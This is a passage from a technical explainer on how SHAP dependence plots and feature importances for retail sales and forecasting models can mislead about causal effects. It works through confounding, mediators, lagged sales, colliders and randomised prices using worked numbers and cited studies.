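Price variation from other sources can determine whether the estimated slope is positive or negative. In the table's last row, raising Var(ν) from 0.01 to 0.03 would reduce the slope to zero, and raising it further would make it negative. *From Confounding to Learning* (2025), which studies pricing on third-party platforms, likewise warns that an estimated demand slope can be positive when supply conditions vary little.

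Upward slopes also appear in real data. *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues, 2026) states that models trained on retail transactions often produce positive elasticities, and attributes them to seasonal demand and customers' preferences for certain products. *Optimizing ARDL Models for Retail Sales Forecasting and Fair Pricing* (2026) also reports positive elasticities in national monthly data from Canada. These are positive partly because inflation raised prices and the value of sales together.

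Garg and colleagues at Walmart build a neural network that cannot forecast higher sales at a higher price. On a sample of items whose elasticities they treat as known, the network's elasticity estimates were off by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.42 for a boosted-tree model with the same restriction. Like Zalando's, this restriction limits only the sign of the estimated price effect. In the linear example with a fitted slope of +0.5, the best-fitting slope that is not positive is zero, so the restricted model would predict the same sales at every price. In the example with a slope of −3, the restriction would have no effect because the slope is already negative.

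### Promotions planned for busy weeks

Hidden demand can also distort the apparent effect of promotions. Suppose a promotion raises sales by 40%, but the retailer tends to schedule promotions for weeks that would be 10% busier anyway, for reasons the data do not record. Sales in promotion weeks are then 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54 times those in other weeks, so the model learns an increase of 54%, about a third more than the true effect. If the model predicts the logarithm of sales and has no interactions, the two columns of dots in the promotion plot are 0.43 apart instead of 0.34.

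Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, measured this kind of error in generated data, where the true effects are known. The data cover 20 products in 18 stores over 260 weeks. Expected sales depend on the product, the season, hidden demand that typically moves sales by about 25%, and the retailer's plan:

| Part of the plan | True effect on expected sales |
|---|---|
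| Temporary price cut | Elasticity of −2.5 |
| Lasting change in the regular price | Elasticity of −0.5 |
| Promotion | +40% |
| Display | +25% |
| Promotion and display together | A further 15% |
| First week with nothing planned afterwards | −15% |

Iyer generated two versions of the data. In one, the timing of price cuts, promotions and displays is random. In the other, merchants plan them more often when hidden demand is high. In a week when hidden demand is one standard deviation above normal, the odds of each are about 2.7 times what they are in a normal week.

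The study compares LightGBM, a package for boosted trees, with a "world model", a neural network that keeps a running state for each product and updates it week by week from the plan. Iyer calculated each model's lift, its forecast with the plan minus its forecast with nothing planned. The table shows each model's lift divided by the true lift, so 1 is correct. The ranges cover three world models trained with different random seeds.

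| Part of the lift | World model, random plans | World model, busy-week plans | LightGBM, random plans | LightGBM, busy-week plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cuts | 1.09–1.13 | 1.22–1.27 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Promotions | 1.04–1.08 | 1.29–1.38 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Displays | 0.91–1.02 | 1.81–1.93 | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| Whole plan | 1.10–1.14 | 1.33–1.40 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

Planning promotions for busy weeks made both models overstate every part of the lift. They overstated the effect of displays the most, probably because its true size is small. An extra 10% of hidden demand makes a 25% effect look like 37.5%, half as large again. Hidden demand does not explain all of the error, however, since LightGBM overstated the display effect by 39% even when promotions were planned at random.

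Forecasts were more accurate with busy-week plans than with random ones, because planned promotions carried information about demand. The world model's forecast error was about 14% lower, and LightGBM's was 17% lower.

### Why the usual checks passed

Iyer put the models through a series of checks that an analyst might use to decide whether to trust a lift. With busy-week plans, the three world models did as follows:

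| Check | Requirement | World models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Baseline and lift add up to the forecast | 3 of 3 |
| Randomisation | The lifts change when random weights replace trained ones | 1 of 3 |
| Stability | Models with different seeds rank the lifts alike | 3 of 3 |
| Price direction | A deeper cut almost never lowers the forecast | 3 of 3 |
| Actual sales | Forecasts for planned weeks match sales | 3 of 3 |
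| Second model | The lifts rank much as LightGBM's do | 3 of 3 |
| Measured cause | The response to a lasting price change matches a comparison between stores | 0 of 3 |

Iyer stopped counting the randomisation check as evidence because some good models failed it and some broken ones passed. The other checks can catch real faults. When Iyer shuffled the prices in the training data so that the models could not learn from them, the models estimated the lift from promotions at about twice its true size, and the price-direction check caught this. Ordinary LightGBM models also failed the price-direction check, because their forecasts change in steps and sometimes fall slightly after a deeper price cut.

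No check in the table detects the inflated lifts. Actual sales in planned weeks were high, so they matched the forecasts. The world model and LightGBM ranked the lifts similarly, with a correlation of 0.75, but both were trained on the same data, in which promotion weeks were also busy weeks. A third model trained on those data would probably have produced a similar ranking. Such agreement shows that the pattern is in the data, but not what caused it.

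SHAP has the same limit, because it can only describe the fitted model's response to the plan, which is what Iyer's lifts measure. Iyer calculated TreeSHAP values for LightGBM, but used them to check whether the two models agreed on each part of the plan. An earlier audit on real data plots the agreement without giving figures. Iyer's study shows that the model SHAP would explain can be wrong about promotions, but it doesn't show how large the error in the SHAP values would be, because it never compares them with the known effects.

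### Good choices, wrong quantities

An inflated lift estimate can still be useful for choosing between weeks. Iyer used each model to pick the better half of the planned product-weeks. With busy-week plans, the world models' picks captured more than 99% of the lift in the best possible half and LightGBM's captured 97%, compared with 45% for a random half.

The world models were less reliable on the size of the lift. With busy-week plans, their total absolute error was 44–48% of the true lift. Iyer concludes that a merchant who orders stock to match the estimated lift will buy too much. But much of this error has causes other than the busy-week plans, since it was still 34–35% with random plans. LightGBM's error was higher with random plans (56%) than with busy-week plans (50%).

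The total forecasts for planned weeks were only 6–9% above actual sales, so a buyer who ordered stock to match them would have done reasonably well. The inflated lift does more damage when it is used on its own, such as to stock up for a promotion in an ordinary week or to decide whether a promotion pays for itself.

Iyer repeated the test on eight variants of the busy-week data, changing one setting at a time. The world model overstated the lift by 23–42% and LightGBM by 16–35%. Making merchants follow demand more closely did not increase the bias. The linear formula allows this, but each variant used only one seed.

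### Temporary cuts and lasting price changes

A price slope can mislead even without hidden demand, because it mixes the effects of temporary and lasting price cuts. A temporary cut encourages customers to stock up now and buy less later, while a lasting cut does not. A row with a price of €1.49 may come from either kind of week, and the dependence plot puts both at the same point on the price axis.

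In Iyer's data, the true elasticity for lasting price changes is −0.5, a fifth of that for temporary cuts. The world models' estimates for lasting changes were about −2.4 with random plans and between −3.1 and −3.3 with busy-week plans. The error remained with random plans because the training data contained mostly temporary cuts, and the models treated a new regular price as another temporary cut. For a lasting 10% price increase, an elasticity of −3.2 implies a 26% fall in sales, but the true fall is 5%. A retailer who relied on that estimate would reject a price increase that might well be profitable. LightGBM, whose features include recent prices, gave estimates much closer to the true value, at −0.64 and −0.70.

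Only the last check revealed this error. It compared the change in sales at stores whose regular price moved with the change at similar stores whose price did not. The result was −0.73 with random plans and −0.74 with busy-week plans. Both estimates were imprecise, but still precise enough to rule out the world models' estimates.

The same check was inconclusive on real data. Iyer found 38 usable episodes at the Chicago chain Dominick's in which one store's regular prices differed from those of its neighbours. The measured price response was −0.33 (95% interval −0.68 to 0.01). The world model and LightGBM estimated responses about twice as large, at −0.73 and −0.63. However, the method used to measure the response also produced −0.26 when applied to false dates, so the benchmark is too noisy to judge the models by.

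Researchers' simulations assume widely different price elasticities. Hong and colleagues set the average elasticity for regular prices at −1.8, close to the mean of published estimates, and made a discount 1.4 times as effective as an equal cut in the regular price. Iyer used a lower figure, based on experiments at Dominick's in the 1990s in which raising or lowering regular prices by 10% changed volume by only about 3%.

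### Random prices in 82 grocery stores

A larger experiment supports the lower figure. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest that tested 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks, while another 34 stores kept their usual pricing. The average elasticity was −0.34 when estimated from the random prices, compared with −1.97 from the ordinary prices in the other stores over the same period.

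Promotions explain part of the gap. Temporary promotions accounted for 93% of the chain's price changes before the experiment, and an estimate from non-experimental prices also includes the effects of whatever else happens in promotion weeks. When the three researchers allowed for promotions, the two figures became −0.32 and −1.08, closing a little more than half of the gap. A gap remained when they used only changes in regular prices, and none of the standard statistical corrections they tried reliably removed it. They suspect the rest comes from prices that follow demand.

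Two evaluators of the 2026 version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2026), were not fully convinced. Roemheld objected that the experimental figures imply profit opportunities far larger than the industry's margins. At an elasticity of −0.34, a 10% price increase would reduce the chain's unit sales by only about 3%, so it is odd that the chain had not already raised its prices. The other evaluator suggested that part of the gap between the observational and experimental elasticities may come from the assumed shape of the demand curve rather than from bias.

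If these objections are right, the true elasticity may lie somewhere between the two estimates, but a dependence plot could not show where. For a log-linear model of the ordinary stores, the plot's average slope would be about −2, or about −1.1 if the model also included a promotion flag, and each plot would accurately describe its model.

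## How proxies, mediators and past sales redistribute credit

Recording the trade fairs would solve the hotel's problem, but a feature's SHAP values can differ from its effect on sales even when the table records every relevant variable. Several columns usually contain the same information, and some measure steps between a cause and the sales it produces, so SHAP can credit an effect to the wrong column.

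### Proxies that summarise several causes

Suppose good weather, local events and paydays each raise a shop's sales and also bring more cars to its car park. The shop records all four. With every variable measured from its average,

sales = weather + events + paydays + noise

cars = weather + events + paydays + separate noise.

The three causes and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 4. The cars themselves have no effect on sales.

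Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, analyse these equations with letters in place of the shop's variables. They use the Shapley formula to divide R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a linear model explains. Weather alone explains 1/4 of the variation in sales. Cars alone explain 9/16, because the car count combines all three causes. Adding the cars to a model that already has the three causes leaves R² at 3/4. But when each variable's contribution is averaged over all the orders in which the variables can be added, the cars get 0.255 and each true cause gets 0.165.

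This calculation divides accuracy, as SAGE does, so it gives credit to any informative column. Interventional SHAP would give the car count no credit if the model were an ordinary linear regression trained on plenty of data, because its coefficient would be zero. But many sales models, including those built with XGBoost, are regularised, meaning that training penalises complexity, and such a penalty favours one feature that carries the information of three. If a linear model minimises the mean squared error plus twice the sum of the squared coefficients, all four coefficients come out at 0.4. The car count has twice the standard deviation of each cause, so its bar in the importance ranking is twice as long. This strong penalty lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.68, but the car count still ranks first with half the penalty.

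Another reason boosted trees favour the cars is that the best single predictor is likely to get the first split. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied how long such an early advantage lasts by simulating five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. The top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tested.

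Averaging over models makes the ranking more repeatable but does not identify the cause. If only one of five correlated features affects sales, an even split of importance credits the other four with an effect they do not have.

### Mediators between a cause and sales

Advertising brings people to a website, and some of the visitors buy. Suppose that

visits = 2 × ads + noise

sales = 3 × ads + 5 × visits.

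One more unit of advertising adds 3 sales directly. It also adds 2 visits, each of which adds 5 sales, so its total effect is 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 sales. A model that includes both advertising and visits learns coefficients of 3 and 5. Its dependence plot for advertising therefore rises by only 3 per unit, and the other 10 sales appear in the plot for visits. A manager who compared those 3 sales with the cost of the advertising might cancel a profitable campaign.

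*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits a feature's contribution to a forecast into a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the feature's contribution when the other features keep their usual distribution, and the indirect part comes from the change the feature causes in the others. The paper shows that interventional SHAP values contain only the direct part.

Conditional SHAP does not credit ads with the full 13 either. Suppose ads have a variance of 1 and the noise in visits has a variance of 4. In a week with one extra unit of ads and the two extra visits it normally brings, the forecast is 13 above the baseline. Conditional SHAP assigns 7.25 of this to ads and 5.75 to visits.

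Removing visits from the model solves the problem in this example, because the coefficient of ads then rises to 13. But the forecasts get worse, because the model no longer includes the random ups and downs in visits, which typically move sales by 10 units. An analyst who chose columns by test error would therefore keep visits. Google's *Control variables*, a guide for its marketing software, warns that small gains in predictive accuracy do not guarantee better causal estimates.

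*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares estimated causal effects with SHAP values on real US mortgage applications. It estimates that race raises the denial rate by 1.9 percentage points directly and by 6.1 points through mediators such as credit scores and debt relative to income. SHAP attributes only 0.8 points to race. The paper says the mediators cause this shortfall. They can explain the missing 6.1 points, but SHAP still shows the whole direct effect in the advertising example, so the gap between 0.8 and 1.9 needs another explanation. It may come from averaging. If 0.8 is a mean absolute SHAP value, it would be at most half the size of the effect it describes, as with any yes-or-no feature in an additive model.

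Some columns are mediators for one feature and confounders for another, so neither keeping nor removing them works for both. Google's *Full-funnel MMM*, a guide to marketing mix models (which estimate how advertising affects sales), gives the example of searches for a brand's name. Television ads lead people to search for the brand, which makes searches a mediator for those ads. Searches also increase both spending on search ads and sales, which makes them a confounder for search ads.

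With invented numbers, let searches = 2 × TV + noise, search ads = searches + noise, and sales = 3 × TV + 5 × searches + 1 × search ads. If the two noise terms have the same variance, linear models give these results:

| | TV | Search ads |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of one more unit, with the other budget fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Coefficient with searches in the model | 3 | 1 |
| Coefficient without searches | 8 | 3.5 |

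Keeping searches in the model hides most of television's effect. Removing them more than triples the apparent effect of search ads and still underestimates television's. Google avoids this by using two models, one for searches and one for sales. In this example, they would give television a total effect of 13, made up of a direct effect of 3 and an effect through searches of 2 × 5 = 10. The analyst must then measure the confounders of searches as well as those of sales.

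### Last week's sales

Past sales can hide an effect in the same way, because an earlier price affects today's sales through the sales of the weeks in between. Suppose that, apart from a constant,

sales = 0.7 × last week's sales − 9 × price.

If the shop permanently raises its price by €1, sales fall by 9 units in the first week. In the second week, they are 9 units lower because of the price and another 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 units lower because the previous week's sales were lower. The weekly drop keeps growing and approaches 9 / (1 − 0.7) = 30 units.

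| Week after the increase | Change in sales | Part under price | Part under last week's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | −15.3 | −9 | −6.3 |
| 3 | −19.7 | −9 | −10.7 |
| 4 | −22.8 | −9 | −13.8 |
| Eventually | −30 | −9 | −21 |

The last two columns show the changes in the interventional SHAP values. The dependence plot for price has a slope of −9, less than a third of the long-run effect. Even a price increase that lasts only one week reduces sales by 30 units in total, because the weekly losses of 9, 6.3, 4.4 and so on add up to 30.

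This is one reason why past values often dominate importance rankings. In *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026), the previous day's demand was by far the most important of 118 features, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 8,470 megawatt-hours. SHAP can credit past demand with some of the effect of a long heatwave.

### Carry-over or persistent demand

The figure of 30 units is correct only if the 0.7 represents true carry-over, which means that selling less this week causes lower sales next week. This could happen if customers form habits or recommend the product to friends. But last week's sales would also be a good predictor if demand were simply slow to change. Suppose instead that

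sales = demand − 9 × price

demand = 0.7 × last week's demand + noise.

A lasting €1 increase now lowers sales by 9 units in every week and never by more. If the table has no column for demand, the model can work out last week's demand from last week's sales and price. The best forecast is then

0.7 × last week's sales − 9 × price + 6.3 × last week's price.

Last week's sales have the same coefficient as before, so their dependence plot has the same slope with or without carry-over. The two cases differ only in the last term, which removes the influence of last week's price from last week's sales.

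Leaving out last week's price also distorts the estimated effect of the current price. Suppose prices change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one week to the next, and price and demand contribute equally to the variation in sales. A linear model without last week's price then gives the current price a coefficient of about −4.2, less than half its true effect of −9. Keele and Kelly, who tested such models for political data, say that, more generally, including the past outcome biases the other coefficients downward if the errors persist over time. Wilkins (2018) replies in *To Lag or Not to Lag* that adding further lags of both the outcome and the predictors easily solves this problem. In this example, adding last week's price brings the coefficient back to −9.

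We cannot tell from the coefficient of last week's price whether there is carry-over, because a positive value could reflect either persistent demand or customers stocking up during price cuts.

Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, found a better test in American households' purchases of bottled water. Before a hurricane, people rush to buy water, and many end up with an unfamiliar brand, probably because their usual one has sold out. If buying a brand made people more likely to buy it again (carry-over), some of them should have stayed with the new one. The study compared 15,838 households affected by 14 hurricanes with about twice as many unaffected households. Buyers immediately returned to their earlier pattern, so the researchers found no sign of carry-over. A standard choice model, which relies on ordinary price changes, did indicate carry-over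 in the same product category.

The result concerns the choice of brand for one product, and other categories may differ. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) proved that records of choices alone can never rule out zero carry-over. With additional assumptions, they estimated that carry-over accounted for between 10.8% and 72.2% of choices across the categories they studied. Levine and Seiler point out that a temporary discount can win lasting customers if carry-over is strong, but has smaller long-term effects if people mostly follow stable preferences.

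Past sales can also influence the retailer's decisions. If a manager cuts the price after a weak week, last week's sales affect both this week's price and this week's sales, so they confound the effect of this week's price. They also mediate the effect of last week's price on this week's sales. Google warns that a single regression cannot recover the combined effect of current and earlier decisions in this case.

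### Columns that record the consequences of sales

Returns and leftover stock are consequences of sales. A forecast cannot use them, because nobody knows them in advance. But an analyst who trains a model on past weeks just to find out what drives sales might include them, and they would make the model much more accurate.

In a week without deliveries, sales equal opening stock minus closing stock. A model with both stock columns can therefore predict sales perfectly without using price, and if it does, price has an interventional SHAP value of zero in every week. The dependence plot for opening stock rises by one unit of sales per unit of stock, which could be misread as showing that customers would buy every extra unit the shop stocked.

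Returns usually absorb only part of the credit. Suppose sales = demand − 9 × price, and customers send back a tenth of what they buy, give or take some noise. If demand has a variance of 100 and the noise in returns has a variance of 1, the best linear forecast is

5 × returns − 4.5 × price.

Including returns has halved the apparent effect of price. The plot for returns slopes upwards, although encouraging returns would not increase sales. Ma and Tourani proved that when credit depends on the information a column provides, a direct consequence of the outcome always gets positive credit, just as a direct cause does.

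### Colliders

A collider is a variable that two others influence. Even if those two are unrelated overall, they become related among cases with the same value of the collider. A model that includes the collider uses this relationship.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate the problem with a medical model that has only two features. A doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The simulated glucose level is

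glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Carbohydrates from breakfast average 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

The best forecast of diabetes from the two features is

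probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3))).

For three patients with the same glucose level of 130, it gives:

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Conditional SHAP value of carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | +0.41 |
| 60 | 21% | +0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04% | −0.09 |

A large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose level, so diabetes is less likely than it would be without one. Reading the plot causally would wrongly suggest that the breakfast protects against diabetes. Carbohydrates still belong in the model because they help explain the glucose reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it removes noise from another feature. Interventional SHAP also gives a downward slope, since the formula's output falls as carbohydrates rise at any fixed level of glucose.

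Including a collider in a model can reverse the apparent effect of a true cause. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe made a high body mass index increase the risk of diabetes. The model also included two measures of blood sugar, which were colliders because both body mass and diabetes raised them. High body mass then got negative Shapley values, as if it lowered the risk.

The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them by intervention. It replaces E[Y | X, S] in the Shapley formula with E[Y | X, do(S)], where Y is the outcome, X the feature of interest and S the set of other features present. A glucose level set by hand would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the carbohydrates receive exactly zero credit. The method requires a known causal graph without hidden confounders, and its values generally no longer add up to the forecast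 minus the baseline.

Returns can act as a collider in a sales model. Suppose a faulty batch of jars adds two returns a week, but customers discover the fault only at home, so it does not affect sales. If the model includes a column for the fault, the best linear forecast becomes

5 × returns − 4.5 × price − 10 × fault.

The fault appears to reduce sales by 10 a week. Its coefficient is negative because the fault accounts for some of the returns, which would otherwise raise the model's sales prediction.

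### A subscription business with known effects

In real data, several of these mechanisms usually operate at once and nobody knows the true effects. Dillon and colleagues therefore simulated a company whose 10,000 customers decide whether to renew a subscription. Their XGBoost model uses eight features: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the customer, sales calls and the regional economy. How much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they encounter also affect renewals, but are hidden from the model.

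To find a feature's true effect, the researchers set it to one value for every customer, generated the data again and recorded the share who renewed. They repeated this for up to 20 values and drew the resulting curve over the SHAP dependence plot. The curve and the plot both use log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of renewing to the chance of not renewing.

| Feature | SHAP values as the feature rises | True curve | Mechanism |
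|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Fall | Rises slightly | Hidden confounder (product need) |
| Ad spend | Rise | Flat | Proxy for usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | Rise | Flat | Mainly a hidden confounder (product need) |
| Sales calls | Rise too little | Rises | Mediators |
| Economy | Rise | Rises about as much | None, because it is independent of the rest |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported have the three longest bars in the importance ranking. A manager who acted on them in that order would cut discounts, which help sales slightly, and then spend more on advertising, which has no effect.

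The simulation's code shows how each gap arises. A customer whose need for the product is one standard deviation above average has about 3.5 times the usual odds of renewing, before counting any indirect effects. The sales staff offer this customer a discount about 6 percentage points smaller. Raising the discount from 10% to 30% increases the odds of renewing by only about 7%, so product need easily outweighs the discount. Hidden demand causes the same kind of bias for price.

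Customers who need the product more also report a larger share of the bugs they encounter. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one lowers the odds by less than 2%. The upward slope for bugs reported therefore comes from the kind of customer who reports them.

The company sets each customer's ad spend at slightly less than their monthly usage, which ranges from 0 to 1. It adds 1 if the last upgrade was less than two time units ago and another 1 if it was less than one unit ago. Usage and recent upgrades both make renewal more likely, and an upgrade has its strongest effect in those first two units. Ad spend therefore combines two causes of renewal in a single column, and the regularised trees use that column in place of the causes and so credit it with their effects. Because the table also includes both causes, double machine learning can correct this error, but it cannot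 correct the error for discount.

Each sales call raises the log-odds by about 0.27, or the odds by roughly 30%. Of that 0.27, only 0.035 is direct, while 0.105 comes from the interactions that a call creates and 0.126 from the call making customers feel a greater need for the product. Dillon and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the SHAP values to the interactions column, which is almost a copy of the calls column and receives much of the credit. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true curve. Dropping the other columns works because the simulation assigns calls at random. If staff had called their keenest customers more often, the calls-only model would have exaggerated the effect.

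The economy also varies randomly and is unrelated to the other features. Moving from the weakest to the strongest economy roughly doubles a customer's odds of renewing, and the SHAP plot shows this effect well.

The researchers chose all the numbers in the simulation, so it shows that these errors can occur together in one accurate-looking analysis, not that they are common. Readers would question a chart in which bug reports appear to win customers, but the ad spend error is easy to miss because its chart looks plausible. According to the article, the company might discover that mistake only after spending the money.

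Greenwell and Schappler, data scientists at the retail analytics company 84.51°, adapted the example as a warning to their own industry. *The challenges and dangers of causally interpreting machine learning models* reduces it to four features and one hidden confounder, and applies it to offers that customers may or may not redeem. The top-ranked feature had a negative slope although its true effect was positive. A proxy with no effect ranked second, ahead of the feature that caused both the proxy and the outcome.

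## When SHAP values match causal effects, and what adding a causal graph changes

In the simulated subscription business, the SHAP plot for the economy closely followed the true curve, while the plots for discounts and advertising did not. The economy varied at random, independently of the other features, which is the simplest case in which a plot is accurate. A result about partial dependence plots gives more general conditions.

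### A plot with the same formula as a causal adjustment

A partial dependence curve shows the average forecast when every row gets the same price and keeps its other features. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which calculates a causal effect from ordinary records:

partial dependence at p = average over rows of f(p, rest of row)

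E[sales | do(price = p)] = average over rows of E[sales | price = p, rest of row]

A good model's forecast f is close to the average sales on the right side of the adjustment formula, so the two calculations give nearly the same number. But the adjustment formula is valid only under the back-door criterion, which requires that none of the other features is a consequence of price and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a path between price and sales that starts with an arrow into price, such as price ← local demand → sales.

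Suppose the hotel whose data left out trade fairs adds a column for them. The partial dependence plot then shows 80 rooms at €100 and 60 at €150, which match what the hotel would sell at each price if it charged that price every night. Without the column, the plot shows 64 and 76.

This model is additive, so the interventional SHAP values of price follow the partial dependence curve, shifted to average zero. They fall from +10 at €100 to −10 at €150, which is the correct drop of 20 rooms.

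Conditional SHAP still gets the effect of price wrong. On fair nights it assigns price +6 at €100 and +2 at €150, and on ordinary nights −2 and −6, so the drop is only 4 rooms on either kind of night. Because most €150 nights are fair nights, the dots average +1.2 at €150 and −1.2 at €100, and the plot as a whole slopes upwards even though the model has the confounder and forecasts perfectly. An analyst who hopes for a causal reading should therefore start from interventional SHAP.

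In Zhao and Hastie's data on 506 areas of Boston, house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. With the other features held fixed, however, a random forest's predicted price falls with distance, mainly close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that location affects crime and other local conditions, which in turn affect prices. If so, the raw pattern reflects the total effect of distance, while the model's curves reflect only the direct effect because they hold these consequences of location fixed.

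### What has to hold

For a dependence plot made with interventional SHAP, five conditions together are enough:

| Condition | How a sales model can break it | Can the sales table reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The other features block all confounding | Managers set prices using knowledge that the table lacks | No |
| The other features include no consequences of the plotted feature or of sales | The model includes site visits or returns | Not without knowledge of the business |
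| The data cover the whole range for each kind of row | Low prices occur only in promotion weeks | Yes |
| The model has learned the response accurately | A penalty on complexity shrinks a weak price effect | Partly |
| The response is roughly additive | Promotions work better in holiday weeks | Yes |

Timing helps with the second condition, because a column the shop fills in before setting the price cannot record a consequence of that price. Zhao and Hastie use this reasoning for online news articles. Editors usually choose the keywords near the end of the process, so the other columns can be confounders but are unlikely to be consequences of the keywords.

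Hidden confounding is the hardest problem. According to *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020), observational data alone cannot show whether the back-door criterion holds. Adding a confounder to the table does not always solve the problem. Suppose a store's promotion budget influences its prices and sales. Head office sets sales targets that influence the budget and prices, while local demand influences the budget and sales. The budget is both a confounder of prices and sales and a collider of targets and local demand. Including only the budget closes one back-door path but opens another through targets and local demand, so the model also needs one of those two variables.

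A low test error is also not enough to establish that a model fits accurately. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict cars' fuel economy, and whether predicted fuel economy rose or fell with acceleration time depended on the model. They conclude that a causal reading needs a good model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot, and that even then the plot should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

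### Random prices

Randomising a feature removes the need to meet the hardest condition for that feature. If the hotel tosses a coin every evening to choose between €100 and €150, half of the nights at each price are fair nights. Average sales are then 80 rooms at €100 and 60 at €150, so a model with price as its only feature learns the correct price effect, with SHAP values of +10 and −10, even though nobody has recorded the fairs. In the Midwestern grocery experiment, a log-linear model trained on the random prices would have a price plot with a slope of about −0.34, compared with about −2 for the stores that kept their usual pricing.

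Randomizing prices does not correct the other plots. If managers still schedule promotions for busy weeks, the promotion plot is as misleading as before. The price plot can also become misleading if an analyst adds returns or closing stock to the model, because both depend on what customers bought at the random price.

A model may also understate an effect that is present in the data. Suppose the true price elasticity is −2, the randomly set log prices have a variance of 0.01, and everything else that moves log sales has a variance of 0.20. A linear model that minimises the mean squared error plus 0.01 times the squared coefficient learns a slope of −1. Its mean squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.20 at the true slope, so its test score is only slightly worse even though it misses half of the price effect. A retailer that has paid for a price experiment would do better to estimate the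 price effect directly than to read it from the SHAP plot of a forecasting model.

### How business researchers read SHAP values

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one row). In 63 of them (42%), researchers mistakenly drew conclusions about the data, not just about the model. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. Three quarters of the 63 papers appeared in what Ragodos and colleagues count as top journals.

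The conclusions were mostly of three kinds: that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that it matters more than another, or that it belongs among the few most important. Ragodos and colleagues built a measure for each:

- Directionality is the share of test rows in which a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its true effect. For effects close to zero, the SHAP value only has to be small.
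- Concordance is the Spearman correlation between the feature ranking for one row and the ranking by true effect.
- Relevance is the share of the k features with the largest true effects that also appear in the explanation's top k.

The researchers simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features. A linear rule decided who got a loan, with a weight of 5 for the credit score, 3 for income, 0.1 for being married and 0 for sex. The credit score depended on four of the other features, and married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner. A neural network predicted 86% of the test decisions correctly. They then explained the network's predictions for 100 applicants.

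SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance, and its concordance was close to zero. LIME did better on all three measures. In another 100 datasets with independent features and no noise, SHAP's average directionality generally fell below 0.5 once there were more than 20 features.

The low directionality score is weak evidence about dependence plots. In a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value depends on which side of the feature's mean the row is on. In the three-feature sales model, the SHAP value of price is +30 at €3, zero at €4 and −30 at €5. Its sign matches the negative effect of price only in the €5 weeks, so directionality is 25%, even though the model and the SHAP values are both exact. The dependence plot still shows the right direction because it plots the SHAP value against price. The low score does rule out the common claim that a positive SHAP value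 means a feature raises the outcome.

### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP value by the feature's value minus its mean. For price, which has a mean of €4, the SHAP values at €3 and €5 give 30 / (3 − 4) and −30 / (5 − 4). Both equal −30, the correct effect per euro. At €4 the result is 0/0, which is undefined, and near €4 the division magnifies small errors in the SHAP value.

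In the loan simulation, this raised concordance from about zero to about 0.6. Relevance improved for the top two to top five features. Directionality improved for many features, especially the credit score, but worsened for being married and having a cosigner.

The errors that remain come largely from the model. One simulated applicant, John, is married, which puts him above the average for that feature. Because the true effect of marriage is positive, SHAP applied to the true rule would give his marriage a positive value, but for the neural network the value was negative. The network had learned a different relationship, perhaps because marriage and having a cosigner are correlated. When the researchers made all the features independent, both concordance and relevance rose. Better prediction also helped, but even a network with a near-perfect score of 0.99 for separating approvals from rejections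 had SHAP values with the wrong sign for some features.

Dividing by the distance does not remove interactions either. For promotion in a promoted holiday week, it gives 63 / 0.75 = 84 units, which equals the gap between the dots in the dependence plot and is less than the model's response of 100 units.

Ragodos and colleagues also tried the correction, together with a simpler network, on real home-loan applications. Directionality improved for ten of the twelve features, but they treated the coefficients of a published logistic regression on the same data as the truth. The test therefore shows that corrected SHAP values come closer to those coefficients, which could themselves be biased by hidden confounding. Their loan simulation had no hidden confounders, but real sales data can have them.

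### SHAP as a replacement for regression

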